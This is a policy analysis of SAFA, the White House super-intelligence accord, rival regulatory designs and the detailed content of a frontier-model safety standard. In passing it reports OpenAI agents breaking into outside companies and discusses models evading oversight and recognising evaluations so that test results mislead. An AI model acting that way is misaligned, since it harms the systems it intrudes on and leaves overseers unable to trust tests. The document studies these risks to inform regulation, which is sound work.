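| | Hassabis's proposal, July 2026 | SAFA, as reported in September 2026 |
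|---|---|---|
| Government supervisor | Yes | None |
| Who tests models | The body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | Third parties, and possibly SAFA itself |
| Penalty for failing | Eventually, exclusion from the US market | Not announced |
| Slowdown | The body could coordinate one | Not among the reported functions |
| Models covered | All above a benchmark threshold | SAFA would set the benchmarks, but membership is undecided |

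The reported plan for SAFA doesn't include a slowdown, and this omission matters most for anyone who hopes to use SAFA in a coordinated pause. The companies have a good reason to leave it out, since a joint halt without a government order is the legally riskiest thing they could agree to. SAFA could still write the conditions for ending a pause that a government imposed, but nothing in the reported plan would let it start one.

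Membership is also unsettled. Meta and many developers of open models probably won't face the first round of assessments. SAFA's standards could apply to them if their models reach the threshold, but a voluntary body has no obvious way to make Meta submit a model. Stan notes that the companies haven't set out SAFA's enforcement powers.

The working group is also debating whether SAFA should run its own tests. CAISSI, a centre in the US Commerce Department known as CAISI in reports up to September 2026, already tests frontier models. Some members of the group think it lacks the resources to keep up and want SAFA to add further tests. If CAISSI and SAFA tested for the same dangers and got different results, a developer would prefer to publicise the result that let it release the model. The companies and the government would need to decide in advance which result counts.

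Judging by the names under discussion, the companies appear to want people whom others will take seriously. Candidates for the senior posts include Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed science policy in the Biden White House. The possible scientific advisers are Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluation organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISSI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. 李 reports that nobody had formally approached some candidates.

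The companies approached Sriram Krishnan about becoming chief executive, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). Krishnan was a partner at the venture capital firm a16z and then advised the White House on AI until June 2026. He would know the industry and the administration well, which would help him set up the body but could be a weakness if he had to rule against the companies that founded it.

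### The September accord

On 29 September, five days after the SAFA report, President Trump published a separate agreement, "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign.

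The companies committed to put technical controls on their frontier models, monitor the models internally, have independent auditors check them, and give their boards oversight of the whole system. The controls include protections against models getting into computer systems they aren't supposed to use, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

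A company that breaks the accord faces no penalty. The agreement is voluntary and leaves room for federal legislation later, though *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) quotes a description of it as "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

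The accord set no dates. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force, and the White House published deadlines that evening. They appear in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each company has committed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and say which technical controls it will introduce and when |
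| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls, and try to convene independent board members to check that the company is complying |

These deadlines make the accord easier to check. On 1 January anybody can ask six companies whether they have hired an auditor, and a company that hasn't will find it awkward to explain why. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Each company also has to hire its auditor a month before its deadline for writing the standards the auditor would presumably apply.

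The larger problem is that the standards are "internal", so each company can set its own. Suppose one company's standard requires that a model never use stolen passwords in a thousand tests, and another's allows it to do so five times. Both companies would have minimum internal standards and could pass an audit. The accord therefore sets dates for company safety policies but doesn't create a common safety standard.

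SAFA could supply the common text, and the accord could bring in companies that SAFA might otherwise miss. Meta, for example, has signed the accord but isn't expected to face SAFA's first assessments. But the six companies must choose auditors by 31 December, and SAFA may not exist by then, let alone have decided which auditors are qualified. The companies could fix this by agreeing now to replace any auditor who later fails to meet SAFA's requirements.

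The task force includes people who know how an industry regulator works. Its chair, Jay Clayton, now director of national intelligence, once ran the SEC, which supervises FINRA. One vice chair, Andrew Ferguson, chairs the FTC. The government is evidently still interested in what the companies do, even though it has declined to supervise SAFA.

### Rules that smaller rivals can't afford

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects that the largest developers would be writing rules their smaller rivals can't afford to follow. 李 reports a similar concern within the industry that SAFA could become a barrier to entry and that some competitors, especially open-source developers, would struggle to take part in writing the standards.

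Testing has large fixed costs. Suppose complying with a standard costs $20 million a year for staff, computing power and audits. Anthropic takes in that much in less than three hours at its third-quarter rate of revenue. A company with revenue of $200 million a year would have to spend a tenth of its revenue to comply.

In August the largest AI companies met officials at the White House and came away with a voluntary framework for government reviews of frontier models, but the government kept the rules private, which left smaller companies unhappy, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. They can't budget for rules they can't read, and their larger competitors have had a chance to discuss the rules with officials.

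Hassabis would answer that small companies have nothing to fear, because only frontier models would need testing. He also thinks developers would want the frontier label for its prestige. The exemption would protect a startup while it is far behind, but the startup would face the burden of testing when it catches up and begins to threaten the companies that wrote the standard. Charging fees in proportion to revenue would help, as would letting any developer use SAFA's tests and equipment.

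Hassabis wants labs to help fix critical vulnerabilities after release, but even a well-funded open-model developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. He has a serious reason not to exempt open models, though. He told Axios that within 18 months they could have dangerous biological and nuclear capabilities that no government could recall. A strict rule for open weights might therefore be justified, even though it would also help companies that keep their weights private.

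The best test of such a rule is whether it treats equally dangerous models alike. If a model gives a novice real help in making a biological weapon, SAFA should object to its release in any form that can't prevent that use. The developer of an open model that shows no such ability shouldn't have to promise that it can recall every copy. Open-model developers would have more reason to trust the rule if they helped write it and could see the evidence behind each threshold.

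A purely voluntary SAFA couldn't shut many companies out. Gomez's objection becomes serious when governments, insurers or large customers start to require SAFA's certificate, but only then would the certificate begin to deter anyone. Supporters of a strong SAFA therefore have to show that its entry requirements are fair, because keeping membership voluntary wouldn't avoid the problem.

### Whether self-regulation delays law

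Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation isn't enough for AI, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, also criticised letting the labs police themselves, as Stan reports. Some state legislators share the concern. A government that can point to an industry body may feel less need to pass a law, and the companies may lose interest in asking for one.

Biologists' experience gives some support to this fear. Congress let private companies choose whether to follow the NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA, and this turned out well because the danger was small. Private laboratories would have been just as free to ignore the rules if the danger had been large.

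State legislators have an extra reason to worry, because opponents of state laws could argue that SAFA, once it exists, makes those laws unnecessary. The heads of the leading labs want the United States to set the terms instead of a "patchwork of states", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). A state that gave up a binding law in exchange for a voluntary standard would lose the power to punish violations.

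But voluntary rules can also help produce laws, as ASME's boiler code and Anthropic's safety policy did. Legislators may find it easier to adopt tested rules than to write their own for a technology they don't understand. Hassabis expects this to happen, and wants the tests to become compulsory once they work.

He gives no date and doesn't say who would decide whether the tests are good enough. If the companies decide, they can always say the tests need another year. They could answer Gates more convincingly by writing an end date into SAFA's charter. For example, SAFA could promise to submit its tests to Congress within 18 months and publish the results of every test it had run by then, so that legislators could judge them.

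This would help little if Congress didn't act. But at present there is hardly a federal bill for SAFA to delay. The White House's draft order had already stalled when the plan for a body without government oversight became public, and 李 reports that Congress was making slow progress before the November elections. SAFA seems to be at least as much a result of the delay as a cause of it. The objection would be much stronger if the companies used SAFA to oppose a bill that had a real chance of passing.

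### Whether the companies have earned trust

On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories object that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also point out that Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause in February. According to The Next Web, the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster development, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

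The statement is about Anthropic, not SAFA, but it is relevant to any body that Anthropic helps to run. Anthropic abandoned a promise when it decided that competition had made keeping it too great a disadvantage, and a member of SAFA might abandon a standard for the same reason. OpenAI's record also raises concerns, because its agents broke into outside companies before it had agreed to any common rules for testing them.

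Anthropic could reply that this is why developers need an outside standard, as it argued when it dropped the commitment. Someone who distrusts Anthropic's promises should prefer a rule that Anthropic can't change alone.

The reply works only if SAFA is independent enough to be a third party. Under the reported plan, the three companies are designing it, looking for its leaders and deciding what it will be allowed to do. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, which Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded in 2023, told The Information that such bodies may not solve the problem. The person thought that companies and policymakers sometimes create a new institution mainly to answer public concern.

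The founders could give up some control of SAFA before asking outsiders for trust. They could commit several years of funding in advance, so that no company could threaten to withdraw its money over a decision it disliked. They could also let the independent directors choose their own successors and require SAFA to publish every vote on a test or threshold. Outsiders would then depend less on the companies' sincerity, though these steps would not prove it.

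### Whether the danger is exaggerated

Jensen Huang thinks some AI companies exaggerate the danger. At a technology conference in Paris in June 2025, he told reporters that Amodei seemed to believe AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Anthropic denied that Amodei had ever claimed this. Huang argued that the safe way to develop AI was in the open, where others could examine the work.

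Both sides have commercial interests in this dispute. Nvidia sells chips to nearly every developer and might sell fewer if they all slowed down. The leading labs might gain from frightening the government into rules that keep competitors out. We therefore can't judge how dangerous the models are from either side's motives.

Evidence from 2026 makes the strongest version of Huang's view hard to maintain. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Hassabis describes current cyber risks as "warning shots". Biological and nuclear dangers are less certain. Hassabis forecasts that open models could have these dangerous capabilities within 18 months, and a standards body should test that forecast instead of assuming it is true.

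Huang's objection is also weaker against testing than against a pause. If every developer had to submit each new model 30 days before release, customers would get each model a month late, but the interval between models would stay the same as long as developers kept working during the review. If the danger proved small, society would have lost about a month in total, and SAFA could then relax the tests, as NIH relaxed its DNA guidelines. A general slowdown would do much more harm if he were right, so it needs stronger evidence.

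Nvidia nevertheless signed the September accord. Huang can presumably accept audits and internal controls while opposing a new regulator, and many people who doubt the worst predictions might do the same. To support a standard, people need to agree that a developer should know, before selling a model, whether it can break into a hospital's computers, but they don't need to agree on the chance of catastrophe.

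### The case for leaving it to the companies

Supporters of an industry body have two main arguments. The companies employ most of the people who understand frontier models, and legislation is slow.

Both are largely true. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. ChatGPT appeared halfway through, so legislators had to add rules for a kind of product that the first draft had barely considered. The three companies hope to have a working body about six months after Hassabis's essay. But legislators can sometimes move quickly. California's 2025 law on frontier models took less than nine months from introduction to signature.

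The argument from expertise has limits. Company researchers are needed to work out how a model might cheat on a test or what an attacker would need from it, but they have no special knowledge of how much risk the public should accept. There are also experts outside the companies, such as Nguyen and Tabassi, who wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations about the Bessent plan. Nguyen had been chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, and Tabassi had been chief AI adviser at NIST, the government's standards institute.

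Governments do have trouble keeping such experts, partly because AI companies pay so much more. Hassabis proposes that the industry pay for experts who work for the standards body instead of the companies. That is probably the best argument for his original plan, and the government could still supervise the body. The industry also funds FINRA, but the SEC can reject FINRA's rules.

Speed is a better reason to start SAFA without the government than to keep running it that way. SAFA could draft common rules for reporting incidents while Congress debated, and developers would benefit from them immediately. It would be much harder to justify letting developers decide for years how safe their own products must be.

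### Comparing the alternatives

Critics of SAFA have proposed several alternatives, which differ mainly in who can stop a dangerous release and how long each would take to set up.

| Arrangement | Who sets the requirements | Who could block a release | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFA as reported | A body the companies create | Nobody, on the powers announced so far | Companies may leave or ignore it |
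| Federally supervised body | A body with government oversight | The government, once passing the tests is compulsory | Needs an administration willing to supervise it |
| Public regulator | A federal agency | The agency | Needs a law and expert staff |
| Competing private regulators | Government sets the goals, private firms the methods | A licensed regulator, or the government | Developers may choose the most lenient |
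| International oversight | Governments jointly | National governments, unless a treaty says otherwise | Slow, and the United States and China distrust each other |

### A public regulator that can block releases

Amodei called for binding federal regulation in a June 2026 essay, and Anthropic published a legislative proposal on testing frontier models alongside it. He wants an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. According to Axios, the agency would be able to block releases from the day it opens, whereas Hassabis would begin with voluntary tests.

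Such an agency would bind Meta and every other developer that wanted to sell in the United States. Companies that obeyed it wouldn't need an antitrust exemption, and citizens could hold elected politicians responsible if it failed. A developer could challenge its decisions in court, which Anthropic could not easily have done while negotiating the release of Mythos and Fable without established rules. Published rules would probably have served both Anthropic and the public better than a sudden export-control order.

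The FAA also shows that a public regulator can depend too heavily on the companies it oversees. It had long allowed Boeing employees to do some of its certification work. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and a House committee concluded in 2020 that FAA oversight had been badly inadequate. An AI agency without its own experts would probably delegate even more, because AI changes faster than aircraft design.

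A blocking power also needs limits, because an administration could use it against a company it disliked or in favour of one that had supported it. The well-defined process that Amodei wants would need written tests, published reasons and a right of appeal. SAFA could usefully draft the tests even if an agency made the decisions.

Anthropic has asked for a strong public regulator while helping to build SAFA, a private body with no regulator above it. These plans are consistent if SAFA is a temporary substitute for a public regulator, but would look much less so if Anthropic accepted it as a permanent one.

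### Competing private regulators

Legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark proposed a different arrangement in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They think governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules, and that self-regulation doesn't make companies accountable to the public.

Under their scheme, the government would first decide what results it wanted, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents. It would then license private regulators that could show they could achieve those results. Every developer would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that missed the targets.

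This would avoid giving one body a monopoly. If a regulator demanded an expensive test that achieved nothing, developers could switch to another one. A small company like Cohere might find a regulator that specialised in its kind of product. No group of incumbents would write the rules for everyone.

Developers could also choose whichever regulator is most lenient. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate their mortgage securities, and an agency that gave a poor rating risked losing the business. The pressure to be lenient would be greater in frontier AI because there are so few customers. With six developers and three regulators, each regulator would have two clients on average, and losing one could cost it half its income.

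Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by judging regulators on their results. That would work well for frequent, measurable harms, such as fraud committed with chatbots, but poorly for a catastrophe that has never happened, because a lenient regulator and a strict one could have identical records until one occurred. The government would have to judge the regulators' methods instead, which would require much of the expertise the scheme was supposed to make unnecessary.

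California considered a version of this idea in SB 813, a bill that state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025. The state would have designated private organisations to certify AI developers. Certification would have been voluntary, but a certified developer would have gained some protection in lawsuits over injuries or property damage. The bill did not become law.

The protection from lawsuits would have given developers an incentive to join voluntarily, which SAFA currently lacks. It could also have left an injured person with less compensation because a private certifier had made a mistake. A safer arrangement would protect a developer only while it met the standard and told the certifier everything it knew about the risk.

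### International oversight

The EU and 21 countries asked for international supervision of frontier AI on 22 September. The next day Sam Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down, and asked for national and international standards, as Stan reports. OpenAI has also asked Washington to lead work on global standards for AI systems that improve themselves.

An international body could deal with dangers outside any American regulator's jurisdiction. A model that escaped from a data centre in one country could attack computers in all the others, and a developer refused permission in California could train its model abroad. Smaller countries also have a fair complaint about SAFA, because they would bear some of the risk from American models while three American companies decided which tests those models had to pass.

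The obstacle is political. Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety by early October, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Without the United States and China, an international body would cover few of the leading developers. The 21 countries and the EU could still agree on common requirements for models sold in their own markets, which would matter to companies that want customers there.

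Hassabis hopes to start in the United States and build international standards from there. Once his tests were compulsory for the US market, they would apply to foreign frontier models too. That would put pressure on Chinese companies that want American customers, but would do little about those that publish their model weights for anyone to download.

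## What a safety standard for frontier models must specify

A federal agency, an international body or SAFA would each have to write requirements precise enough that a developer could fail to meet them. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have already tried. Their texts are fairly exact about paperwork and deadlines, but they let developers make most decisions about how much danger is acceptable.

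The most detailed text is the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which sets out ten safety and security commitments, from writing a risk framework to reporting accidents. The code is voluntary, but developers can follow it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the safety chapter "the clearest articulation to date" of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. The European Commission could begin enforcing the act's rules for these models on 2 August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

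California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), is shorter but binding. Large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027, although Illinois gives developers another year to produce their frameworks. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as substantially harmonised, while *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls New York's "another unique state standard". Both descriptions are fair because the states share key definitions but set different deadlines.

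### Why principles are not enough

On 4 December 2026 the Ditchley Foundation, which runs discussions on international affairs, published the ten Dumfries House Principles on AI. They grew out of a September meeting between King Charles and AI leaders at a Scottish country house. *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) lists people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Nvidia among the participants. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* goes further and calls companies signatories, but says it is unclear whether the principles bind them.

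*Tech leaders agree to Dumfries House Principles for AI development* (The New Statesman, Ghana, 2026) lists the ten headings. One, "AI is an essential engine of human progress", isn't a requirement. None of the headings contains a measurement, a deadline or a named decision-maker, so a developer couldn't fail any of them. Some could become testable if somebody added those details.

| Heading | A version that a developer could fail |
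|---|---|
| "Prudence at the frontier is common sense" | The company does not use a new model for AI research until outside testers have reported |
| "Human accountability must hold where stakes are ultimate" | A named executive signs every decision to release a frontier model |
| "AI should be safe, honest, and transparent by design" | In 3,000 varied tasks, the model never gives a false account of what it did |

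The foundation would probably reply that it wasn't trying to write a standard. *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the foundation meant to offer values and limits against which companies and governments could judge their choices. John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, said it was up to engineers to put the principles into practice, which would include making clear who is accountable at each stage of a system's life.

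### Which models and companies the standard covers

California defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The law places the heaviest duties on developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. New York uses the same two figures, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*. The state first defined large developers by computing power but switched to revenue when it amended its law (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*).

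The computing threshold is already out of date because, by Kaplan's account, most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below it and so wouldn't count as frontier models. Lawyers could dispute the number of operations, since the total includes work on any earlier model that the developer modified, but a standard shouldn't depend on how that dispute is resolved.

California's legislators expected their definition of a frontier model to become outdated, so from January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change it. The department has to favour definitions that a developer can apply before training starts and that outsiders can verify. A definition based on computing power meets both conditions better than one based on a model's abilities, so it is hard to replace even when it covers the wrong models.

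The revenue test has a different weakness. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors but no product could train a frontier model without writing a safety framework. It would still have to publish basic facts about the model and report serious incidents.

The AI Act covers models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones, and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations does. The Act's code of practice lets a developer skip outside evaluation if its model scores no higher on quick benchmarks than one that has already passed a full assessment, and the developer can foresee no new kind of danger.

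A common standard could combine these approaches. Developers that trained a model with more computing power than a low threshold would have to run a short set of benchmarks on it, and the results would determine whether the model faced the full requirements. Developers would know before training whether they had to run the benchmarks, and a very efficient model would be exempt from them only if it fell below the threshold.

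### Which dangers count

Samwald and colleagues require developers to assess four dangers in every covered model:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of human control over the model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

Developers must also look for other risks to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. This open-ended search might reveal a danger that the drafters hadn't thought of, but an auditor would struggle to show that a developer hadn't searched hard enough.

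California covers a narrower range of risks, which doesn't include manipulation. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with one of the same classes of weapon, evading its developer's or user's control, or committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

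The wording leaves out some cases that most people would want a standard to cover. Suppose criminals use a model to steal $1 million from each of 2,000 companies. The losses total $2 billion, but the developer could argue that they came from 2,000 separate incidents. If the criminals directed the model at every step, the developer could also argue that it had meaningful human oversight.

One exclusion in the California law is better drafted. A developer needn't count information that people could already get in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. If other AI models counted as sources, each developer could defend a dangerous answer by pointing out that a rival's chatbot gives it too.

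### Thresholds and Anthropic's test for faster research

For each of the four named dangers, the EU code requires a developer to define measurable levels of capability. At least one level must be beyond what the model can already do, and the developer must estimate when one of its models will reach a new level. It must also leave a safety margin, partly because its testers may have missed some of the model's abilities.

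The developer still chooses the levels and decides how much risk is acceptable at each. California also leaves these choices to the company. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends this approach, arguing that companies have much of the relevant expertise and that rules written too early could entrench ineffective policies. It also lists how detailed the frameworks should be among the choices California still has to make. The level of detail largely determines whether anyone could use a framework to find a developer at fault.

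Whether a company has met a safety threshold can depend on a few words. Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research covers a doubling of progress that has happened or looks likely. In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had based its conclusion that it met the threshold on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". If the policy had covered only observed progress, the company could have reported that it was still below the threshold.

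An outsider might have disagreed even then. Five days earlier METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speedup probably came from AI's help with research. Whether the overall rate of progress had doubled depends on how representative well-specified tasks are and which earlier period is the baseline.

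The averaging period also matters. Suppose a capability index had been rising 10 points a year and then began rising 20 points a year. Three months after the change, the average annual rate is 20 points if measured over the latest three months, but only 12.5 if measured over the latest 12. The 12-month average won't reach 20 for another nine months. Two developers with identical progress could therefore cross the threshold nine months apart if they used different averaging periods.

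A threshold that counts expected progress as well as observed progress is safer, since it gives a developer time to prepare. But a forecast is hard to audit, and a company could avoid the threshold by forecasting less progress. A standard could fix the index, baseline and averaging period for observed progress, and separately require each developer to file a dated forecast with its assumptions. Auditors could then compare earlier forecasts with what happened.

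### How hard testers must try

A test result depends on how hard testers try to draw out a model's abilities, a process researchers call elicitation. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of breaking into a computer on each attempt. A tester who tries once will probably record a failure, but one who makes 100 independent attempts has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of recording at least one success.

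Samwald and colleagues' code requires testers to be as skilled as the people who might misuse the model, and to give the model the tools it would have in normal use. Testers should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and enough computing power for long or repeated runs. The code gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate testing period for most dangers. Qualified testers might have a doctorate in a relevant subject or three years' experience.

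The developer must usually bring in independent testers too. It can go ahead without them if it searches early and finds nobody qualified, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. Its report to the EU's AI Office must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can check whether the summary is fair.

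California requires much less. A large developer must describe how it uses outside assessors and, before each release, summarise its risk assessments and the extent to which outsiders took part. A company could apparently comply by disclosing that no outsiders took part.

Even the EU code sets no minimum number of attempts and no common pass mark. It relies on terms such as "state of the art", which don't need amending as research advances but leave room for disagreement about which method is best. The drafters could specify numbers for at least some requirements.

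### What 3,000 clean trials can show

Consider a requirement that a model must use stolen passwords in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks where it has the opportunity. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

To rule out a rate of p with 95% confidence, testers need enough trials to bring this chance down to 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0, approximately. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

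p ≈ 3/n.

With p at 0.001, n comes to about 3,000. One failure would raise the number of trials needed to about 4,750.

Passing a test of 1,000 trials with no failures shows only that a model's failure rate is probably below 3 in 1,000. A model that fails on average once in 1,000 tasks has a 37% chance of passing this test. If its developer could run the test three times and report only the best result, the chance would rise to about 75%. A standard must therefore require developers to report every attempt.

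The trials must also differ from one another. If testers ran 30 scenarios 100 times each, and the model always behaved the same way within a scenario, they would have only 30 independent trials. Seeing no failures would then rule out only failure rates above about 10%. Even a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 may be far too high for a model in wide use, since a model that performed a million such tasks a day could fail 1,000 times a day. Showing a rate below 1 in a million would take about 3 million trials without a failure.

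All of this assumes the model behaves the same in tests as it does elsewhere. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

A model that suspects a test may still behave normally. But if it always behaves well when it suspects one, the 2,880 of 3,000 clean trials in which it did so would provide no evidence about its conduct in real work. The remaining 120 would support an upper bound no lower than 2.5%, which is 25 times the limit. Testers would need about 75,000 trials to get 3,000 useful ones, and they would still have to assume that a model that didn't mention a test hadn't noticed one.

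More trials of the same kind are therefore a poor solution. Samwald and colleagues require monitoring after release and evaluations that fairly reflect behaviour outside the test. They also suggest that developers document how the test environment differs from real conditions. A standard could go further and limit failures in samples of real work inside the company, where the model is less likely to recognise a test. Those samples can't safely replace tests for catastrophic behaviour, though, because a single failure in real work could be catastrophic.

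### Safeguards and the security of model weights

The standard must state which protections a model needs once it crosses a threshold. The EU code gives examples such as filtering dangerous material out of the training data, monitoring what users ask and limiting early access to vetted customers. Developers needn't adopt any particular one, but their safeguards must be "appropriate" and hold up against attackers who try to trick or retrain the model. California requires developers to describe how they apply safeguards but doesn't name any.

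A standard could specify a result and let developers choose the method. For example, it could require that skilled attackers need more than 500 hours, on average, to find a general way around a model's weapons filter. If attackers find such flaws at random and at a steady rate, the arithmetic of the password test applies, and the developer would need about 1,500 hours of attacks without a success to show that the model meets the standard. The 500-hour threshold might be wrong at first, but people could debate it openly and change it.

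The security rules are the most concrete part of the code. At a minimum, developers must protect a model's weights against insiders and against an outside group roughly equal to ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and no existing access to the company. The measures listed in the code include keeping a register of every device that holds the weights, encrypting stored copies, checking employees' backgrounds and reviewing access rights at least every six months. A company may substitute other measures if they achieve the same objective.

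An intelligence agency could spend far more than €1 million on an attack. The code covers such attackers only if they are among the developer's "other expected threat actors", so two companies might disagree on whether the same government counts. Anthropic listed security against well-resourced attackers among the measures that the whole industry would need. It is one measure that a common standard could require even though no company will promise it alone.

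Some of the listed measures need numbers too. The code suggests limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, but doesn't set a rate. If the weights fill one terabyte, a thief sending out one megabyte a second could take them all in less than 12 days. At ten kilobytes a second, the theft would take more than three years. A standard could require a limit low enough for the company to notice a theft long before it was complete.

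Developers are exempt from the security commitment if their model is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. That is reasonable for theft, since a thief would gain little. But the exemption should depend on how the models compare on each dangerous ability, because a model could be worse overall than an open one and still be better at virology.

### Use inside the company

A developer can use a new model for research for months before any customer sees it. California has the more useful rule here. A large developer's framework must cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades human oversight, and the developer must review its safeguards before using a model extensively in-house. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its internal risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Illinois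 will also require frameworks to address internal use, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

The office receives the summaries but doesn't approve the use. A company could also start using a powerful model the day after it sends one quarterly summary and not mention it until the next, and three months is a long time when AI progress is speeding up.

The EU code requires developers to assess risk throughout development, using lighter tests at chosen points. But the full assessment and the report explaining why the risks are acceptable only have to be finished before the model goes on the market. The report must describe how the company has used the model to develop or oversee other models, so it discloses that use only after it has happened. A developer that used its best model only internally might never have to file a report on it.

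OpenAI's rules, published in November 2026, are stricter on paper. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. A common standard could adopt the same checkpoints if it defined "use by staff". The definition probably shouldn't cover one researcher asking a few questions, but it should cover the first task that helps to train another model, because Amodei's proposed waiting period would delay that use.

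### Reporting incidents

The EU code and California's law both set deadlines for telling the government about an accident, but they count different events.

| Event | EU code: first report due | California: report due |
|---|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 15 days, if the harm is catastrophic |
| Theft of a model's weights, with nobody hurt | 5 days | No clear duty |
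| A death | 10 days | 15 days, if it followed from stolen weights, loss of control or a catastrophic risk |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury from a critical safety incident | No separate deadline | 24 hours, to a suitable authority |

The EU deadlines start when the developer learns, or reasonably suspects, that its model was involved in an incident. The developer then updates its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and files a final report with an analysis of the cause within 60 days of the resolution. New York sets a 72-hour deadline for incidents that meet its own definition.

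The second row of the table shows the largest gap in California's law. A stolen model could help attackers anywhere in the world, but the theft is a reportable incident only if it leads to death or injury. The same condition applies to loss of control. The law does cover a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, provided that the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. When OpenAI's agents broke into other companies, the EU code's five-day deadline would probably have applied to a developer that had signed the code, but California's might not have.

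A standard should also cover near misses, because they are more common than disasters and developers can learn similar lessons from them. Developers who follow the code consider near misses in their risk assessments and include patterns of them in incident reports, but a near miss alone doesn't start a reporting deadline. These texts also don't require a company to warn its competitors. California keeps the reports confidential and will publish only anonymised summaries, once a year from 2027, so another developer with the same fault could wait a year to read about it.

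### Stopping work and resuming it

Under the EU code, a developer may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, or soon won't be, the developer must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the risk assessment. This is a pause under a standard, but the developer decides when it starts and ends. The Commission can intervene, including by recalling a model from the market.

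California law imposes no comparable duty to stop. If a company's own framework contains one, the company must comply with it and must not make false statements about its compliance. A developer can therefore keep its legal risk low by committing to little in its framework.

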